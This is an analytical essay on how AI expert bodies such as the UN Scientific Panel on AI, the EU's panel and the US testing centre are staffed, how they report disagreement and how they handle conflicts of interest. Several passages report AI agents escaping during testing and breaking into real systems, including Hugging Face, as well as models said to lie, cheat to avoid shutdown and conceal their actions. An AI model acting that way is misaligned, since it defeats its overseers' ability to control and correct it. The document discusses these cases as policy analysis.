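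The selectors sought other kinds of balance. The European Commission allowed at most three nationals of any one country and preferred the under-represented gender when candidates were equally qualified. Members may not work for or have a contract with an AI provider during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Representatives of industry and civil society sit on a separate Advisory Forum of 174 members.

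These rules don't prevent many members from coming from the same research community. The Institute for Technology and Humanity at Cambridge lists five panel members who work or used to work at its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. They make up a twelfth of the panel, and the members chose one of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, for chair.

The panel's job explains much of its membership. Its experts have to judge the capabilities of general-purpose models, the risk of misuse and "emergent systemic risks", and people who have studied such questions often work at safety organisations. Events have also pushed the panel's agenda towards safety concerns. On 9 October 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, it held a special meeting on loss of control, model monitoring and self-improving AI. A panel of sceptics would probably have had to discuss the break-ins too, though it might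 have treated them as a security problem.

### The US testing centre

The US government's AI testing centre began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported, citing two anonymous sources, that staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. They feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the long-term future should be a priority, would compromise the institute's objectivity. The article also quoted Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

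The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, appointed Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute on 16 April 2024. Slashdot's headline, *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, exaggerated his role, because Elizabeth Kelly was already the institute's director.

Two years later, under President Trump, a similar background may have lost Collin Burns the job of director at the institute, which the government had by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, but replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still joining, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The White House had realised that Burns used to work for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris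 Fall Stepping Down*. It isn't clear whether the objection was to his views on AI risk or to the company.

Fall resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has also run the centre since July. He is an engineer who researched microscopy, biomechanics and electronics manufacturing, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). The centre has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that the government had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

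Whether this body favours one camp has depended on the administration. Christiano's critics feared that a movement would control the centre, while today's critics fear that politicians will. Political control is harder to detect from a membership list, because a government can keep the same technical staff and not publish their findings.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

The ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026 to find "practical pathways" to trusted and widely available AI. ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General Launch AI for Good* lists its 44 founding members. Twenty-seven are company executives or investors, including the heads of Amazon and Nvidia and the president of Microsoft. Most of the others lead governments, ministries or international agencies, and none of the 44 is listed as a university researcher.

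In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), 37 organisations and 11 individuals complained about the "apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation" on the AI for Good Global Commission. Livingstone, a UN Panel member who signed the letter, told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that groups working with vulnerable people are often the first to hear from people harmed by AI. The Commission says it brings together leaders from civil society, business and government, and that more commissioners will join. Two founding members come from non-profits (The B Team, which is a business leaders' group, and the Human Technology Foundation), so the letter's complaint is better supported for academics than for civil society.

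The commission isn't strictly an expert body. Its members seem to have been appointed mainly because of the organisations they lead, and it has no power to make rules. It is relevant here because it and the UN Panel both presented themselves in Geneva in the same week, and the letter asked the ITU to explain how the two relate.

### Has the concerned camp captured the bodies?

Critics of the concerned camp could argue that a few rich donors paid for a research field devoted to human extinction and attracted people who shared their outlook. On this account, when governments started looking for specialists in AI catastrophe, these people had the right publications. They now sit on the official bodies, decide which dangers come first and recommend their colleagues for the next vacancy. The critics would conclude that a small group's values enter public policy as scientific advice, while people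 already suffering harm from AI have to wait.

This charge has serious support where it concerns the research field. Cremer and Kemp (2024), who have both worked in that field, argue in *Democratising Risk* that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. The approach combines three beliefs: that there is value in moving beyond human biology, that the best outcome contains the most total well-being, and that effects on the distant future can outweigh those on people alive today. One standard definition counts a permanent failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life on Earth without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, a conclusion few members of the public would accept.

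Cremer and Kemp add that philanthropists have given existential-risk institutions hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the approach seems to appeal to important funders. They cite Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the 2023 adversarial collaboration. But they are writing about a research field, not appointments to expert bodies. Someone can also fear extinction without holding any of the three beliefs, because it would kill everyone now alive.

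Bareis and colleagues try to connect the ideas to political power. They point out that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning in a September 2023 speech, and that the center helped draft California's SB 1047. These cases show that the concerned camp can get politicians' attention, but they are weaker evidence of capture, since the governor vetoed the bill. Bareis and colleagues also say that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of US policy, which is hard to believe because he is one of the idea's loudest opponents.

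The most direct criticism of an official body comes from Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. Dignum served on the UN advisory group that recommended creating the panel, so she is hardly hostile to it. Tucker and colleagues observe that the panel's first report gives more attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms and inequalities of existing systems. This emphasis mirrors the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. Without an account of how the panel chose its priorities, readers can't tell whether they reflect the evidence or the panel's membership.

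Tucker and colleagues don't accuse anyone of dishonesty, and they say the panel's incomplete disclosure of its funding and its members' interests is "not evidence of capture". The panel has named four funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. None of them is known as a major backer of existential-risk research.

Comparing appointees with rejected candidates would provide better evidence. Suppose 70% of a panel belongs to the concerned camp. If 70% of the qualified applicants did too, the selectors were probably even-handed. If only 40% did, the selectors or their criteria probably favoured the concerned camp. For the UN Panel, this would mean finding out what more than 2,500 unsuccessful candidates think about AI risk. Emails in which a donor suggested names, or a record of selectors passing over better-qualified sceptics, would be even stronger evidence.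 None of this evidence is publicly available.

Another explanation, an innocent one, is that people who study a danger tend to take it seriously. Sceptics may not even apply to a body on AI catastrophe if they consider the subject a distraction. Nobody expects a committee on volcanoes to include people who think volcanoes are harmless, but everyone agrees that volcanoes erupt, whereas the AI camps disagree about the size of the danger.

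The explanation fits the EU's panel well. It accounts less easily for the emphasis of the UN Panel's report, because specialists in catastrophe are a small minority on that panel. The other members may have found the evidence convincing, or they may have deferred to the colleagues who knew the subject best. If they deferred, the concerned camp's influence came from how the panel works rather than how the UN chose its members, and adding a few sceptics might have changed the report considerably.

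An appointment process can produce a one-sided body even if nobody tries to bias it. If five of a board's nine members are concerned about AI risk, they will adopt the same rules whether a donor arranged their appointments or nobody else applied.

### Has industry captured them?

The opposite charge is that companies have captured the bodies. In the strongest version of this argument, the firms that strict rules would cost the most are helping to decide what counts as a problem. Without denying the risks, they can keep a body busy with wider access and new infrastructure, offer voluntary promises in place of laws, and supply most of the data everyone else relies on. Officials who depend on these companies for information, investment and future jobs have little reason to press them.

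The clearest example is the AI for Good Global Commission, which the progressive news site Common Dreams described as "full of Big Tech executives". The commission's co-chair Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, said the first meeting would focus on AI infrastructure, speeding up AI's effects in areas such as health and education, and "ensuring trust and safety". Most of that agenda is about spreading AI, which suits companies that sell it. It would also suit Rwanda and Togo, whose leaders sit on the commission and whose citizens may have poor access to the technology.

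The evidence from the other bodies is mixed. Only three of the UN Panel's forty members work for Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft, and the EU's panel has no employees of AI providers. But companies can influence a body without seats on it. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN Panel warns against relying on developers to assess their own systems, but bases many of its claims about AI's capabilities on evidence from developers and people close to them.

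In the US, some critics worry that officials could alter or tone down the testing centre's findings to please the technology industry. The centre has stopped publishing its findings, and in September Trump asked companies to do "tremendous self-policing", both of which fit this worry. However, OpenAI has publicly asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which a company trying to silence it would be unlikely to do. Evidence that officials had softened a draft finding after a company complained would confirm the worry. So would evidence that, across several bodies, those with more industry members recommended weaker rules for the same risks.

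Expert bodies also have innocent reasons to include people from industry. Frontier labs know things about their models that outsiders cannot, so a body that ignored them would be badly informed. A commission that wants companies to extend services to the 2.2 billion people who are still offline has to talk to those companies' executives. Whether people from industry should also advise on the rules for their own companies is a separate question.

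The two charges can overlap. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sits on the AI for Good Global Commission, and Anthropic's chief executive has warned of catastrophe. A critic could count Clark as a representative of industry, of the concerned camp or of both. The two groups' interests can also coincide, since an expensive licence for advanced models might please both an expert who fears extinction and a large company that wants fewer competitors. Counting members' employers therefore can't show which camp a body favours.

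### What would a balanced body look like?

Since 1972, the US Federal Advisory Committee Act has required committees that advise the president or a federal agency to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions they perform. The law also requires safeguards against undue influence from special interests or whoever appoints the members. Agencies must write a plan explaining how they will achieve the balance.

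The rule applies to outside advisers, such as the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Trump has asked for a report on AI risks. It doesn't apply to an agency's own staff, so it could not have settled the disputes over Christiano and Burns.

Courts have found it hard to enforce the rule that committees must be balanced. In 1989, consumer groups lost a case about the absence of consumer advocates from a committee on bacteria in food. One of the three appeal judges thought the law offered no standard that a court could apply. Another thought the committee was balanced enough for its technical task. The third thought consumers had a right to be represented, because unsafe food would harm them.

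Balancing an AI committee would be harder, because there is no agreed line between the camps. Suppose its nine members put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The committee has three concerned members and six sceptics if "concerned" means 10% or more, but seven concerned members and two sceptics if it means 1% or more. Each camp could choose the definition that made it look under-represented.

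Even after agreeing on a definition, appointers would have to decide how many seats each camp gets. Equal numbers would imply that the dispute is evenly matched, which neither camp believes. Allocating seats in proportion to expert opinion would require measuring that opinion, and surveys of AI risk give different results depending on whom they include. Giving every view a seat would admit people whose doubts the evidence contradicts.

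Dividing the debate into two camps also leaves out many critics. Tucker and colleagues want more attention to inequality, to people whose languages AI serves badly and to existing laws, but they don't argue that catastrophe is unlikely. A panel split evenly between Hobbhahn's colleagues and Narayanan's might satisfy both camps and still neglect these subjects, because its members would spend their time arguing about catastrophe.

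The phrase about functions in the US law helps somewhat, because the balance a committee needs depends on the decision. A committee that sets security standards for testing mainly needs people who understand computer security, while one that advises on whether to halt the training of advanced models needs a range of views on catastrophe. A single standing panel that handles both kinds of decision will be hard to balance for either.

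Governments could at least publish the balance of views. They could ask every applicant the same few questions, such as how likely a defined catastrophe is by 2100 and which present harms matter most, then publish the spread of answers among applicants and among appointees, without names. Some applicants would adjust their answers to improve their chances, but a large difference between the two groups would give critics of either camp firmer evidence than biographies.

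## How do AI expert bodies report their own disagreements?

Publishing appointees' opinions would show where the members of an expert body stood before they started work, but only the body's own reports can show what they still disagreed about at the end. In the United Nations report of July 2026, the UN Panel describes its mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". On the same page, it says that the text represents "a broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. It doesn't say whether any members rejected particular points, or which ones.

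### Two disputes in forty pages

In about forty pages of main text, the panel says only twice that experts disagree. The first time is in a footnote about economic forecasts. In a large survey of economists, AI researchers and others, most of the disagreement was "within scenarios, not between them", meaning that people who imagined the same progress in AI still disagreed about how labour markets would absorb it.

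The second is in a box about elections. "Some experts" link recent cases to interference that used AI, while "others contest that characterization". The panel gives neither side's reasons, then suggests that the cases may point to a recurring pattern.

Both disputes are between experts in general. The panel never says that its own members took different sides on a question.

In other passages, the panel hints at disagreement without describing it. It calls early evidence on productivity "mixed" and notes that economic forecasts differ by a factor of ten. It contrasts falling employment among young Americans in exposed jobs with Danish data that show almost no effect. It also says "some forecasters" expect AI-written code to speed up progress. Most of these hints are about economics, where disagreement is respectable and doesn't require accusing a colleague of ignoring an existential risk.

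The panel treats loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, as settled. It writes that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, and that current oversight can't manage it adequately. It lists seven subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, supply chains and biological weapons, but loss of control isn't one of them. It doesn't mention that some experts consider the danger remote.

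Journalists at the launch briefing heard more about the uncertainty than governments could read in the panel's report. The report describes AI as advancing towards "ultimately, self-improving systems". At the briefing, held at the United Nations on 1 July, Bengio called self-improvement "just one plausible scenario". He also mentioned researchers who think AI progress has reached a plateau, though he saw no evidence for their view.

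He then told reporters that economists usually disagree because they have different views of where AI is going. The panel's footnote suggests otherwise. A government that wants to settle the dispute should watch AI benchmarks if he is right and study employers if the footnote is right.

### The critics and the co-chairs

Tucker and colleagues say that the panel presents a "smoothed" consensus. They expect forty experts from different disciplines and regions to disagree, and think the panel is valuable because it could show how. They unfairly quote its disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", when the panel wrote only that no member is expected to endorse every point. But the panel reports two disputes in forty pages, which is good evidence for their main complaint.

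They want the panel to publish summaries of its meetings and explain what counts as consensus and how it handles minority positions. They also want it to present the competing views, and the basis for each, when members disagree.

The co-chairs had explained their approach at the launch, a week before this criticism appeared. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and "the minimum we all agree on". She said that forty scientists who have to agree don't drift towards the most alarming claim, and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation.

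That is a reasonable way to write a first report in about a month and a half, the time she said the panel took. But it doesn't fit the disclaimer, because a text that members need not fully endorse can't also be the minimum they all accept. Reporting only that minimum also leaves out how worried the most worried members are. If half the panel thought catastrophe quite likely and the other half thought it barely possible, both halves could have accepted the same sentences.

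In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) doubts that the panel reached the centre. He sees a "compromise through extremes" that pairs enormous benefits with considerable risks. His larger objection is that the panel defines AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", which omits the people who build them. A 2019 definition by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had mentioned "human-defined objectives". When the panel writes that models lie and cheat to avoid being shut down, Salvaggio thinks it mistakes the results of developers' choices for the machine's own conduct. Researchers disagree on this point, and the panel's wording hides their disagreement.

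The panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the UN's FAQ about the panel, so governments did not force this consensus on it. At the launch, Bengio defended this separation from governments by pointing to the political wrangling over climate summaries.

### The International AI Safety Report

The February 2026 edition of Bengio's other report, by contrast, says outright that experts disagree about how likely and how severe a loss of control would be. Some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others find them implausible because they think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

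They also explain where the two sides disagree. A loss of control would require AI systems that can escape human control, tend to use this ability, and have been deployed where they can do harm. Experts disagree about all three conditions. A reader can therefore ask a sceptic which condition they doubt, which is much more useful than learning only that they are sceptical.

Bengio and colleagues state other points without attributing them to a camp, such as their judgement that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control. They used evidence published before December 2025, so they made this judgement before the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere were disclosed.

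Bengio chaired both groups, so the difference probably has more to do with space and procedure than with his opinions. The safety report's team had eight pages for loss of control, while the UN Panel covered it in a few short passages. The team also didn't need forty signatures. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. They give the chair the final decision on scope, writers and exact wording, and require the report to describe where and why experts disagree. For the 2026 edition, the writing team jointly had full discretion over the content, and the chair had ultimate responsibility.

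Giving a chair the final say over wording may serve dissenters better than requiring consensus, because the chair doesn't have to find a sentence vague enough for everyone to accept. But this relies on the chair's fairness, and Bengio belongs to one of the camps he has to describe.

As a safeguard, the 2024 rules let advisers nominated by governments see a near-final draft and have any remaining disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, which officials updated in July 2025, still mentions this option. The rules don't extend it to the writers or the senior advisers, and in 2026 those groups included Kapoor and Narayanan, who were among the people best placed to write a sceptical dissent.

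The *International AI Safety Report* has also become milder in describing its contributors' disagreements. In 2025, they wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". A year later, they wrote that they "differ on some points". On loss of control, the report attributes views to "some" experts and "others" without stating how many hold each view or what probability they have in mind.

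### Confidence terms and government approval

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses fixed terms to report uncertainty and disagreement. Its authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. These ratings determine their confidence in the finding, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. Where they can estimate a probability, they use other terms, such as "likely" (at least 66%), "unlikely" (at most 33%), "very unlikely" (at most 10%) and "exceptionally unlikely" (at most 1%).

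The IPCC tightened its approach to uncertainty after its fourth assessment, from 2007, falsely claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. According to an IPCC document on its procedures, errors in the assessment led to an independent review, and then to changes in how authors evaluate uncertainty.

The IPCC's likelihood terms would have made the UN Panel's consensus harder to write. The panel says that the gap between AI's capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% and someone who puts it at 20% can both sign that. With the IPCC's terms, the first would have to write "exceptionally unlikely" and the second "unlikely", so the members would have discovered that they disagreed.

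The terms have drawbacks for AI, though. "Unlikely" sounds too mild for a one-in-five chance of extinction, so a panel should print the number beside it. And a rating of "low agreement" doesn't show what divides the experts.

Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The scientists can refuse changes that contradict the underlying chapters, but they can't stop governments from cutting material. In April 2014, governments meeting in Berlin couldn't agree on how to group countries by income, so figures showing emissions for those groups were cut from the summary but stayed in the full report. However, a government that has approved every line finds it awkward to reject the science later, a benefit the UN Panel gave up by avoiding line-by-line approval.

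### What consensus leaves out

Consensus is useful because it lets a minister act on a single finding without first working out which scientists to believe. Ressa called her panel's report "the common ground to act from". But consensus also leaves out the most extreme views, and for catastrophic risks those views matter most if they turn out to be right.

Oppenheimer and colleagues made this criticism of the IPCC in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). That year's IPCC assessment projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future speed-up in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists couldn't yet model it well. The IPCC stated this omission, but a hurried reader could easily take 59 centimetres as the worst case. Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted policymakers to hear about the extreme possibilities too, including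 those on which scientists had not agreed.

The IPCC later found a way to report extreme possibilities. In 2021, its likely range for sea-level rise by 2100 under the highest-emissions scenario ended at about one metre. The summary added that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out, and marked this "low confidence". Governments approved the summary line by line, including that sentence, so a consensus document can report an extreme possibility if it is labelled honestly.

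In *Keep It Complex* (2010), Andy Stirling argues that experts should often refuse to give a single answer. He compared about sixty studies of the risks of different ways of generating electricity. Each gave a fairly narrow range, but the studies differed so much that a government could justify almost any ranking by choosing which study to cite. Stirling wants experts to give several answers, each with the assumptions it depends on. Politicians would then have to say openly which assumptions they accept.

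One objection to reporting disagreement is that politicians will choose whichever answer suits them, or use the disagreement as an excuse to wait. A panel that gives one member's dissent as much space as the view of the other thirty-nine also helps any industry that wants to call the science unsettled.

A panel can reduce this danger by reporting how many members hold each view and by requiring dissenters to give their reasons and say what evidence would change their minds. It should also publish on schedule, no matter who objects. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee publishes its dissenting votes, and the dissent doesn't delay its decisions.

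The voting rule also affects how many members it takes to block a text. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an Oxford proposal written before the UN Panel existed, recommended noting dissenting opinions. An advisory council would aim for consensus on the final report but could approve it by a two-thirds majority. With forty members, fourteen would have to object to block a text under that rule, whereas one could block it under strict consensus.

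Whether to name the members who hold each view is a harder question. UN Panel members have promised not to take instructions from governments, but a scientist may still hesitate to contradict their own government in print. Publishing only the number of members who hold each view would protect such scientists, but readers could not tell later which members had been right.

### One finding, written two ways

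The UN Panel can issue short briefs on single topics before its next annual report, which is due in time for the Global Dialogue in May 2027. A brief on loss of control could state its main finding as a consensus:

AI agents may become harder to control as they become more capable. No reliable method exists for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and losing control of them could be catastrophic.

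Or it could set out the disagreement. In this version the numbers are invented, although the probabilities are close to the two camps' medians in the 2023 adversarial collaboration:

> All forty members agree that AI agents have broken their instructions and entered real computer systems, and that no known method guarantees obedience (high confidence). They disagree about whether people will permanently lose control of AI by 2100, with results as bad as extinction. Fifteen members consider this a serious possibility, with a median estimate of 20%. They expect agents to become far more capable than their supervisors, and doubt that methods which work on systems people can correct will work on systems that can resist correction. They have low confidence in their estimate because it depends on theory and on tests of weaker systems. Eighteen members consider this outcome exceptionally unlikely,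 with a median estimate of 0.1%. They expect operators to restrict what agents can reach and to notice dangerous behaviour while it is still minor. They also have low confidence in their estimate, because companies have already neglected basic precautions. The other seven members gave no estimate because they think the evidence cannot support one. The eighteen would raise their estimate if independent evaluators found that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The fifteen would lower theirs if evaluators had not found this by 2030.

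A government could cite the first version to support either an audit rule or a worldwide halt to training. The second version shows that all forty members accept the facts behind a rule on isolating agents during tests, while the case for a halt depends much more on an estimate by fifteen of them. The second version is also several times as long, so whoever edits the summary will be tempted to shorten it to the first.

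## Can employees of AI companies advise on rules for AI companies?

On 21 September 2026, the UN Panel published its first short brief, about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents. None of the panel's forty members is listed as an OpenAI employee, which made the brief more independent. But the agents had escaped during OpenAI's testing, so the people best placed to explain what went wrong worked for the company.

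On most rules for frontier AI, the best-informed advisers have a personal stake in the outcome. A lab's employees know how they trained a model, which tests it failed and how much a safeguard slows it down, while outsiders know only what the lab publishes or lets them test. But the employees also depend on the lab for their salaries and promotions, and often own shares in it. An engineer with $2 million of shares, for example, would lose $100,000 by helping to pass a rule that cut the share price by 5%.

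Excluding insiders has a drawback too. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a study of advisers to the US drug regulator, starts from the possibility that advisers with ties to industry also have more expertise, and tries to measure each adviser's skill and bias separately. Suppose half the safeguards that companies submit to a board are adequate, and an outsider correctly judges 65% of both the adequate and the inadequate ones. An insider recognises 95% of the adequate ones but, because of a bias towards industry, only 45% of the inadequate ones. The insider is right more often overall, 70% of the time, but misses more than half of the inadequate safeguards. A board that mainly wants to catch inadequate safeguards needs the insider's knowledge but shouldn't give the insider a vote.

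### Money, careers, funding and causes

*How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, an article on medical advice, cites a definition under which a conflict of interest is any past, present or hoped-for stake that is likely enough to distort how someone does a particular job. So a person can have a conflict and still judge fairly. The definition also covers a job that someone hopes to get.

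Money is the easiest of these interests to measure. Career worries are harder to see, and can keep people quiet as well as change what they say. Oweke notes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that critics have accused some large technology firms of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. A company's funding can also affect people who have never worked there, such as a professor whose laboratory depends on its grants. Oweke adds that industry pays for much AI research, and that this funding favours commercial uses over the study of effects on society.

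Advisers can also be biased by loyalty to a cause, even if nobody pays them. *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a National Academies study of US drug committees from the early 1990s, calls this "intellectual bias", which means being so convinced of an answer, or so closely identified with it, that one can't approach the question with an open mind. It would be embarrassing for an adviser who has warned of extinction for ten years to conclude that the danger is small, and just as embarrassing for one who is famous for calling it hype to conclude that the danger is serious.

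Company money can push people towards alarm as well as reassurance. A warning that a product could end the world also implies that the product is very powerful, and Salvaggio calls such warnings "free advertising". In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, experts and former government evaluators suggest that the two companies want to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety protocols. Such warnings may benefit the companies, but people who sincerely feared catastrophe would give them too.

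People who have left a company can criticise it more freely because they no longer depend on it for a salary, though they may still own shares. Euronews (2026) mentions Mrinank Sharma, a former safety researcher at Anthropic who wrote that "the world is in peril", and Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher with "deep reservations" about the company's strategy.

One person can also have interests that pull in opposite directions. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, notes that it was unclear whether Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose expected appointment later upset staff at NIST, still had a financial interest in OpenAI, his former employer. He had also been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million, and he supported effective altruism. A stake in OpenAI would be a reason to favour light rules, while the movement's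 fear of extinction would be a reason to favour strict ones. A minister who knew about all these ties still could not have told from them which way Christiano's advice would lean.

### The UN Panel's ties

By Oweke's count, four of the UN Panel's forty members have their main jobs at large US technology firms. The UN list has one each from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* allowed no more than two members to share an employer. This keeps one company from dominating the panel but doesn't limit the industry as a whole, since twenty companies could have supplied all forty members. The same rules bar UN employees but not employees of the companies whose products the panel assesses.

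Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, reports that governments widely agreed on protecting the panel from big technology firms but argued about how independent it should be from governments. The resolution they passed didn't explain how the panel would get its working rules. At the IPCC, by contrast, a meeting of all member states decides the rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

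According to the UN's FAQ about the panel, members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The FAQ mentions no duty to publish these disclosures or to step aside. A UN official said members would not be paid, Citizen Portal reported, so they still depend on their usual employers for income.

The brief on OpenAI shows why a rule about stepping aside would be useful. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, so the panel's Microsoft member worked for a company with a stake in the subject. The members from Google and Meta worked for competitors of OpenAI, which might gain if the panel criticised a rival but lose if the criticism led to stricter rules for every lab. There is no sign that any of these members softened the brief. In it, the panel warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal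 what they do, a warning that AI labs would be unlikely to welcome.

Four days later, Ahmed (2026) made a different allegation in the British newspaper Byline Times. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* claims that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN has acknowledged conflicts of interest. How serious these ties are depends on what the donors stand to gain. A donor who owns shares in a lab benefits from light rules, while a foundation that once gave a lab a grant gets no share of its profits. A tie to a funder like Open Philanthropy, which gave money to OpenAI but is close to effective altruism, could suggest a bias towards alarm as easily as towards reassurance.

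Admitting that conflicts of interest exist means admitting only that there is a risk of bias. The allegation is a good reason for governments to ask the UN for the donors' names, the amounts and the dates, but it isn't evidence that anyone changed a finding.

Removing every member with industry ties would still leave the panel dependent on the companies' evidence. Tucker and colleagues cite benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling as examples. A blogger checked the sources for the panel's discussion of dangerous cyber capabilities and found two Anthropic web pages and a post by a participant in an Anthropic programme (flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*). The blogger goes too far in dismissing all three as marketing, because the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July confirmed that its models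 could attack real systems.

Still, the panel could label evidence from companies that stand to gain from it, and give more weight to statements that hurt the company making them. Anthropic had little to gain commercially from admitting that it had misread its incidents, so that admission is more believable than a claim that its newest model is uniquely powerful.

### Do financial ties change votes?

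The best evidence comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether to approve new drugs. It doesn't have to follow their advice, but *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* reports that the FDA followed it in most cases between 2010 and 2021. Many of these experts have taken fees from drug companies or own shares in them.

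At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, experts who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for the other experts. Without the votes of those who had taken fees, the committee would have recommended removing two of the three drugs from the market.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 FDA advisory meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one adviser declared a conflict. At the 76 meetings where votes on a specific drug could be analysed, advisers with any financial tie were 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug. Excluding their votes would have made the result less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but would not have reversed any outcome. Lurie and colleagues published the study with Public Citizen, a consumer group that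 had threatened to sue the FDA for disclosing too little, so they had a reason to want a larger effect, which makes their result easier to believe.

Lurie and colleagues also found that advisers with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker were 20% more likely to vote for the drug, although self-interest should have made them vote against it. One explanation is that people with financial ties tend to favour industry in general. If so, a Google employee might go easy on OpenAI even though the companies are rivals. The study had only 11 usable meetings for ties to the drug's own maker, too few to detect an effect.

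Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) uses far more data, covering 1,379 advisers and 15,739 votes between 1997 and 2011. She found that the effect of a financial tie depended on whether it was exclusive. Suppose an adviser with no ties has a 50% chance of voting for the company's drug. An otherwise similar adviser with ties only to that company would have about a 60% chance (an odds ratio of 1.49), and one who sat on an advisory board for that company alone would have about an 83% chance (4.97). An adviser with ties to both the company and its competitors would have about a 54% chance (1.16), a difference small enough to be due to luck.

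Other research points to a modest effect. The NHS's *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* summarises a review of 21 studies, in which favourable recommendations of drugs and devices were 26% more likely where there were financial conflicts. For clinical guidelines alone, the estimate was the same size but too uncertain to rule out no effect. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, describes research that found conflicts had little practical effect on vote outcomes.

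One industry employee on a large panel is a small problem, because even a bias that affects that person's vote will rarely change the outcome. The problem becomes serious when a majority of members have ties to the same company. If nine board members vote independently and each has a 50% chance of supporting a company, the company has a 50% chance of winning. If an exclusive tie raises one member's chance of supporting it to 60%, the company's chance of winning rises to only about 53%. If five members have such ties, it rises to about 64%.

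None of these studies proves that the money caused the votes, because companies may hire experts who already like their products. Making an adviser sell their shares would remove a bias that came from the shares, but not an outlook that led the adviser to the industry.

The results also need care when applied to AI. Many of the drug advisers were doctors or researchers who earned extra money from companies. But a full-time employee of an AI lab depends on one company for a salary, shares and a career, so the figures for exclusive ties are the closest match and may still be too low. The studies also covered only financial conflicts. A review by Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces*, found it uncertain whether non-financial conflicts affect recommendations. There is therefore no good evidence on whether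 loyalty to a cause biases an adviser more or less than a consulting fee does.

### Disclosure

Scientific bodies differ in how much they tell the public about their members' interests. Tucker and colleagues compare three of them with the UN Panel:

| Body | What happens to members' declarations |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone can search a database of individual members' forms |
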